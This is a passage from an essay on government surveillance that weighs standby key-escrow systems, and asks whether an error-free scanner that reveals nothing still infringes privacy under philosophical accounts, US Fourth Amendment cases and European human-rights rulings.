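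Most of the devices above work by exposing abuse, so they need a public that can respond. A ledger may show that police searched 10,000 opposition supporters, but it can't make the police stop. If the government controls the courts and newspapers, the ledger might even frighten people by showing how closely they are watched.

Honest key holders could disable the system before such a government took over. If any three of the five destroyed their shares, the remaining two could not use the key. But the holders would have to recognize the danger in time, and destroying the shares would also end the protection against catastrophe. The new government could then issue new keys in a software update.

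None of this fully answers Bostrom's warning about a system kept on standby. Independent holders and public records make a takeover slower and more visible, which gives people a better chance to resist. They can't make a takeover impossible, because a government that can change the law and compel the software's makers can eventually change the system too.

### The case for building carefully and early

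Supporters reply that people should compare these systems with the surveillance they already live under. Segal and colleagues argue that police and intelligence agencies will always operate online, so a communication network free of surveillance is unrealistic. People would still have to trust somebody under the Bandits protocol, but one honest agency could stop an improper search, a check that the FBI's actual search lacked.

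This is a strong argument for adding checks to searches that governments already carry out. Publishing commitments to sealed orders, for instance, gives the police no new power. The argument is much weaker for a system that would open messages outsiders cannot read today, or put sensors in every home. Such a system should be compared with having no such access at all, and by that comparison even a well-guarded key adds a risk.

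For those cases, supporters also argue that governments may adopt something worse after a disaster. Wright points out that after "something really bad" a government might ban strong encryption or demand almost unlimited access to messages. He sees costly decryption as a fallback that would still protect most people. Bostrom similarly hopes that a careful system begun in calm times could forestall a worse one. Frightened legislators will probably choose from whatever designs are available, so it helps to have a good one ready.

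A good design can make a bad policy easier to defend. Monteiro notes that the US attorney general cited Ozzie's proposal in 2019 to support his demand for access to encrypted data, although experts had heavily criticized it. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler worry that other governments could cite a careful system to justify a careless one. According to Monteiro, researchers with a range of views agree that no current proposal for opening encrypted phones or messages is ready for billions of people to use.

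A government could get some of the benefit of a standby system without installing software on people's devices. It could publish a design, pay outsiders to attack it and settle who would hold the keys. A later government would then inherit a plan instead of a working system. The drawback is that deployment would take longer, and Bostrom considered a standby system in order to avoid such a delay.

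## Whether monitoring that discloses nothing still infringes rights

Suppose a government puts a scanner in every phone that reads the owner's messages, notes and photos to detect preparations for a mass killing. The scanner makes no mistakes, and nobody ever misuses it. It reports real plots and erases everything else within a second. Anna, who has never planned to hurt anyone, keeps a diary about her depression on her phone. The scanner reads the diary and clears her, and no person ever learns what she wrote.

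The police do learn that Anna is not a plotter. But if only one person in a million is, this hardly changes what they already believed. The absence of an alarm conveys about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. If the scan wrongs her, it can't be because of what it discloses. Whether she has a complaint depends on what privacy is.

### One scan and four accounts of privacy

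On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone accesses their private information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends this view with the example of a man who leaves his diary in a café and returns to find that a stranger has picked it up. If she hasn't opened it, he has lost control of the diary but no privacy. Macnish concludes that an intelligence agency that collects emails without opening them doesn't violate the senders' privacy.

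He still thinks the agency harms them. In another version of the story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends she has and demands £100,000. The man's privacy is intact, yet he is worse off than if she had read it and kept quiet. The man is also at risk because someone else now decides what happens to his secrets. Anna's scanner keeps no copy that anyone could open later, so she would suffer these harms only if she didn't believe this.

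But the scanner, unlike the stranger, does read the diary. A sniffer dog can't understand what is in a bag, whereas a language model can summarise a diary and draw conclusions about its author. Anna has lost nothing if access requires a person to learn something, but she has lost a good deal if it is enough that a machine interprets her words and decides whether to call the police. The example of the unopened diary doesn't settle which account of access is right.

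The philosopher Julie Inness defines privacy as control over the boundary between the public and private parts of one's life. She imagines a woman who hides under her bed from a peeping Tom. He never sees her, but Inness says he has invaded her privacy by making her hide in a place she should control. Macnish replies that the peeping Tom invades her private space by looking into the room, but only threatens to learn something about her.

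On Inness's account, Anna can object that nobody asked her permission. How serious that objection is depends on what she has a right to control. She still decides which people know about her depression, but she can no longer keep the government's software out of her diary.

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow in ways that suit the setting. The same scanner could be acceptable at an airport, where passengers expect security staff to check their bags, and wrong on a phone, where diarists don't expect police software to check their diaries. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override old expectations if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A diary lets someone think honestly without an audience, so whether scanning Anna's diary is acceptable depends largely on whether she goes on writing honestly.

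A fourth account comes from philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who understand freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. Applied to surveillance, this means that an unchecked power to look is itself a wrong. Suppose the chief of police has a switch that would turn Anna's scanner into an ordinary wiretap, and never touches it:

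| Account | Does a scanner without the switch wrong Anna? | Does the unused switch matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No, unless reading by a machine counts | Only as a risk |
| Control | Yes, if she has a right to keep software out | Yes, because others could learn her secrets without her permission |
| Contextual integrity | Depends on the norms for phones and diaries | Not until someone uses it |
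| Domination | No, if citizens control the rules | Yes, it is the main wrong |

In practice, anyone who can update the scanner has such a switch. Pettit doesn't regard power as domination if the people subject to it can control how others use it. Independent key holders and public records guard against future abuse, but on his view they are also needed because the scanner would otherwise wrong Anna from the day it was installed.

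### A secure system imposed on everyone

Opponents of police access to encrypted data have mostly avoided these questions. They argue that any way in for the police would also let in criminals and foreign spies, which makes the dispute one between two kinds of security. Monteiro considers this argument valuable but points out that it doesn't apply to a protocol that really is secure. A critic who cared only about security would have no objection if a government imposed such a protocol on everyone, including people nobody suspects.

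He illustrates this with a proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Savage. Each phone would store its own unlocking key, which the police could get only by having the phone in their possession for some time and getting the manufacturer's help. The police now break into phones with commercial hacking tools, which more than 2,000 American agencies have bought. The market for these tools rewards people for keeping security flaws secret, and an unrepaired flaw endangers everyone with the same kind of phone.

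Suppose a law required Savage's key in every phone and banned the police from buying hacking tools. Manufacturers might then repair more flaws, and phones might become safer overall. Anyone who equated privacy with security would have to call this law an expansion of the right to privacy, even though it built police access into every phone. Monteiro argues that it would be a mistake to decide the matter only by calculating whether phones would become safer, and he doesn't predict that they would.

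He deliberately leaves open what else privacy involves, but he offers two suggestions. A phone is central to its owner's private life, and there seems to be something intrusive about designing one to treat its owner as an adversary. It also seems to matter that a scanner covers the whole population and runs constantly without suspicion. But he notes that Apple's scanner looked only for images that nobody may lawfully possess, so its critics can't base their objection on what it would have revealed. They would have to show that the phone itself deserves protection, much as the law protects communications regardless of their content.

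*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) argues that cryptography "rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what". It distinguishes overt politics, such as campaigning, from the implicit politics of technical work that shifts power as a by-product. Anna's scanner shifts a great deal of power without leaking anything. The police used to need a reason to look at her diary and an officer with time to read it, but now the state checks it continuously and she can't refuse. A proof of secrecy therefore addresses only part of the objection, though this shift in power doesn't prove that the scanner is wrong, since most people want the police to have some power over would-be mass killers.

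### How people act when they think someone is watching

Even a scan that discloses nothing could hurt Anna if fear of it changed how she lived. Much of the evidence on such "chilling effects" comes from the period after Snowden's leaks in June 2013.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs, before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance. Views had been rising, but they dropped by about 20 per cent and then kept falling. The timing suggests that fear of surveillance caused the decline, but page views can't show why any particular reader stayed away.

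Schneier, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, cites a survey that the writers' organization PEN carried out later that year. Of about 520 American writers, 28 per cent said they had cut back on or avoided social media, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The answers are self-reported and come from a group that cares unusually strongly about free expression.

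Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than observational studies can. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some of 255 participants a reminder that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them how willing they would be to discuss American air strikes on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought surveillance was justified and believed that most others disagreed with them about the strikes. It didn't deter everyone, and the study measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

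None of these studies tested a system that reveals only plots. People responded to what they believed about the government, so a perfect scanner that nobody trusted could frighten them as much as a bad one. A secret wiretap frightens nobody until someone discovers it. Chilling effects are therefore a poor test of whether a scan wrongs someone, but they are a real drawback of any system the public knows about and distrusts.

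Schneier also worries that surveillance could stop a society from reconsidering what it forbids. Gay people had to be able to meet in private, often illegally, before they could persuade others to change the law. He thinks Prohibition might still be in force in the United States if the authorities of the 1920s had had modern surveillance. This is a strong argument against using scanners to enforce ordinary laws. It applies much less to a scanner used only to detect mass killing, which no society is likely to come to accept.

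### The American exception for contraband

The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has considered several tests that reveal almost nothing. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it said that a trained dog's sniff of a traveller's luggage was not a search, because it shows only whether the bag contains contraband. The Court still ruled against the police because they had kept the luggage for 90 minutes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), it said that a chemical test that could show only whether a powder was cocaine was not a search either. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it approved a dog sniff around a car that police had stopped for speeding.

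The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, so a test that reveals only contraband doesn't infringe any privacy interest that the law protects. Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog was a legal fiction. A study that Illinois itself had cited found false-positive rates of 12.5 to 60 per cent in artificial tests.

The Court has been stricter about homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police measured the heat coming from a house to check whether someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The Court held that this was a search, partly because the device could also reveal innocent details, such as when someone was taking a bath. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers took a dog onto a suspect's porch. The dog could reveal no more than the one in *Caballes*, but the Court held that using it there was a search because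 the officers had entered private property to gather evidence.

Anna's scanner would fit the contraband exception badly, because most preparations for a massacre involve things that people may lawfully own. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a hypothetical program that flags someone for lawfully buying fertilizer and a truck and emailing an address in Lebanon. An agent then searches the man's private life, including his bank records, purchases and contacts, and discovers that he is innocent and was asking his uncle for advice about expanding his farm.

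Searches of large databases raise Anna's question more directly. If software checks millions of records and returns three names, the police could be said to have searched either three people or millions. Courts disagree about whether to measure such a search by the size of the database, the filter's setting or the list of results, according to *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

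The issue came up in *Chatrie*, the case about phone location records. Police found a bank robber using a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on. Chatrie's lawyer told the justices that the first step in that process was "a search of every single account" (Rev, *Geofence Warrant Hearing*). The Supreme Court left the legality of that step to a lower court (*Chatrie v. United States*, 2026).

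The law professor Kerr (2026) argues that the extent of a search should depend on what it exposes to human observation, including anything the results imply. By that standard, the police have barely searched Anna. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) also distinguishes such scans from ordinary mass surveillance if they report private details only with high confidence and withhold irrelevant ones.

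Other approaches give Anna a stronger case. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to focus on the government's power to rummage through personal data, which is close to the worry about domination. In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch treated location records as the user's own property, which Google holds on agreed terms. MS Now's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy* concludes that a geofence search without a proper warrant requires Google to break its agreement with every user whose data it touches. On this view, a person could have a complaint even if the search cleared her at once.

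### Europe's sliding scale

European judges have been readier to say that a scan affects everyone it covers. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided the bulk interception of communications into four stages:

1. An agency intercepts communications and briefly keeps them.
2. Software searches them for selected terms or addresses.
3. Analysts read what the software has picked out.
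4. The agency stores the results, uses them and may share them.

The right to private life applies at every stage of bulk interception, but the interference grows as the process continues. The Court did not consider the interference particularly significant when an agency intercepted a message and immediately discarded it. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk if they have safeguards throughout. It found that Britain had violated the right, partly because a minister rather than an independent body authorized the warrants.

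Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled twice on police cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, compared them with a list of wanted vehicles and immediately deleted those that didn't match. In 2008 it said that this did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates were deleted. In 2018, in a case about Bavaria, it reversed that position because the police were checking every driver, and people should be able to travel without the state checking whether they are wanted. Such checks could still be lawful, but they needed a sufficient reason.

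Both courts would probably find that the scanner interferes with Anna's rights, though only slightly if software deletes everything immediately. The government would then have to justify the scan, which it would not have to do under the American contraband cases.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a requirement that messaging services be able to decrypt their users' messages. Monteiro explains that the Court found the requirement disproportionate because it endangered all users' security. He cites a commentator who thinks the judgment may leave room for a decryption method that doesn't weaken everyone's security. A perfect scanner might be allowed on the same reasoning, so the Court may one day have to decide whether there is any other objection to it.

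### Whether catastrophe still excuses general surveillance

A threshold deontologist allows a government to override a right to prevent a great enough harm, but normally only if no less harmful way would prevent it. Likewise, a person may not shoot an attacker in self-defence if she could safely lock him out. If Anna's scanner caught as many plotters as Bostrom's freedom tag, a government could not justify using the tag, no matter how terrible the weapon was.

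A narrower system may catch fewer plotters. The government would then have to justify general surveillance by the extra protection it gives. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people is 10 per cent with no monitoring, 3 per cent with narrow monitoring and 2 per cent with general surveillance. General surveillance removes 8 percentage points of risk compared with doing nothing, but only one compared with narrow monitoring. That one point still represents 12 million expected deaths, which some threshold deontologists might think enough to justify it. A narrower method therefore weakens the excuse for general surveillance in proportion to how well it works, and removes the excuse completely only if it works equally well.

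The narrow scanner may itself need a special justification. If the access account is right and reading by a machine doesn't count as access, the scanner infringes no right to privacy, and the government needs only the sort of reasons it needs for any other policy. If the scan is an infringement, an absolute side-constraint forbids it, however small it is. A threshold view may permit it, and preventing a smaller harm is presumably enough to justify a smaller infringement. That makes the scanner easier to justify as a way to prevent mass killing, but also as a way to prevent kidnapping or burglary.

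If scanning one person is a tiny wrong, scanning eight billion people doesn't necessarily add up to an enormous one, because no individual suffers more than her own scan. Nozick denies that benefits to many people can be added up to justify harming one, and someone who agrees with him can't easily add up tiny wrongs to separate people either.

### Consent and equal burdens

Consent would remove the infringement. Someone who orders DNA can accept screening as a condition of buying it, and Apple's customers could have avoided its scanner by turning off iCloud Photos. A scanner meant to catch plotters can't be optional, though, because the plotters would opt out.

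Owning a phone doesn't amount to consent either. In *Chatrie*, the American government argued that users had chosen to share their locations with Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, partly because Google's prompts didn't describe how much it would collect and sometimes warned that a device would not "work correctly" unless the service was on. The dissenters thought that users had a real choice about turning on the service, but Anna wouldn't have that choice.

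One argument for compulsory scanning is that everyone shares the burden and the benefit. Macnish borrows an analysis by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who asks three questions about any risk: who decides to take it, who benefits and who bears the burden. Often the most troubling arrangement is one in which the person who decides also benefits, while someone else bears the burden. A universal scanner is more like a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Anna doesn't decide, but she bears a small burden and is safer as a result. This partly answers Nozick's complaint that governments impose losses on some people to benefit others.

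The comparison holds only if ministers and police officers carry the scanner too, and if it burdens everyone about equally. An immigrant with undocumented relatives has more to fear from a government device than Anna does, even if it never reports them. Universal scanning also removes the rule that police need a reason to search someone. That rule spares most people, but it puts the burden on those the police find suspicious, who may belong to an unpopular minority.

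### Whether acceptable monitoring spreads

A method that intrudes less on each person can still increase total intrusion. If it exposes a hundredth as much about each person, but the police use it on a thousand times as many people, total exposure rises tenfold.

Geofence warrants show how quickly a new kind of search can spread. The Supreme Court notes that Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. As the demands grew, Google worked with law enforcement on a procedure that hid names until the final step. This may have made the searches easier for judges to accept, but the figures can't show whether the procedure led to more searches or only made them less harmful.

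Garfinkel is more hopeful about the long run. He points out that in pre-industrial villages, whole families often slept in one room and neighbours knew nearly everything about one another. Technology has since given people more privacy from their families and neighbours, but less from governments and companies. He guesses that most people have gained overall, though not those who live under the worst surveillance, such as the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

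Garfinkel thinks AI and secure computation could eventually reverse the losses too, if they become practical enough. Software could do work that now requires staff to see people's data, so in principle institutions would not need to learn anything about the people they serve. The necessity argument would then also apply politically, because institutions that still collected data would find it harder to claim that they had no choice.

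His optimism rests on defining privacy as what people lose when others learn things they would rather keep to themselves. By that definition, Anna's scanner is close to ideal. Someone who cares about domination could reply that a state might know almost nothing about its citizens and still have a device in every pocket that monitors them for the police.

Both could welcome Google's July 2025 change, which moved location histories from its servers to users' phones. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. People can still look up where they have been, and no police software checks the records first.
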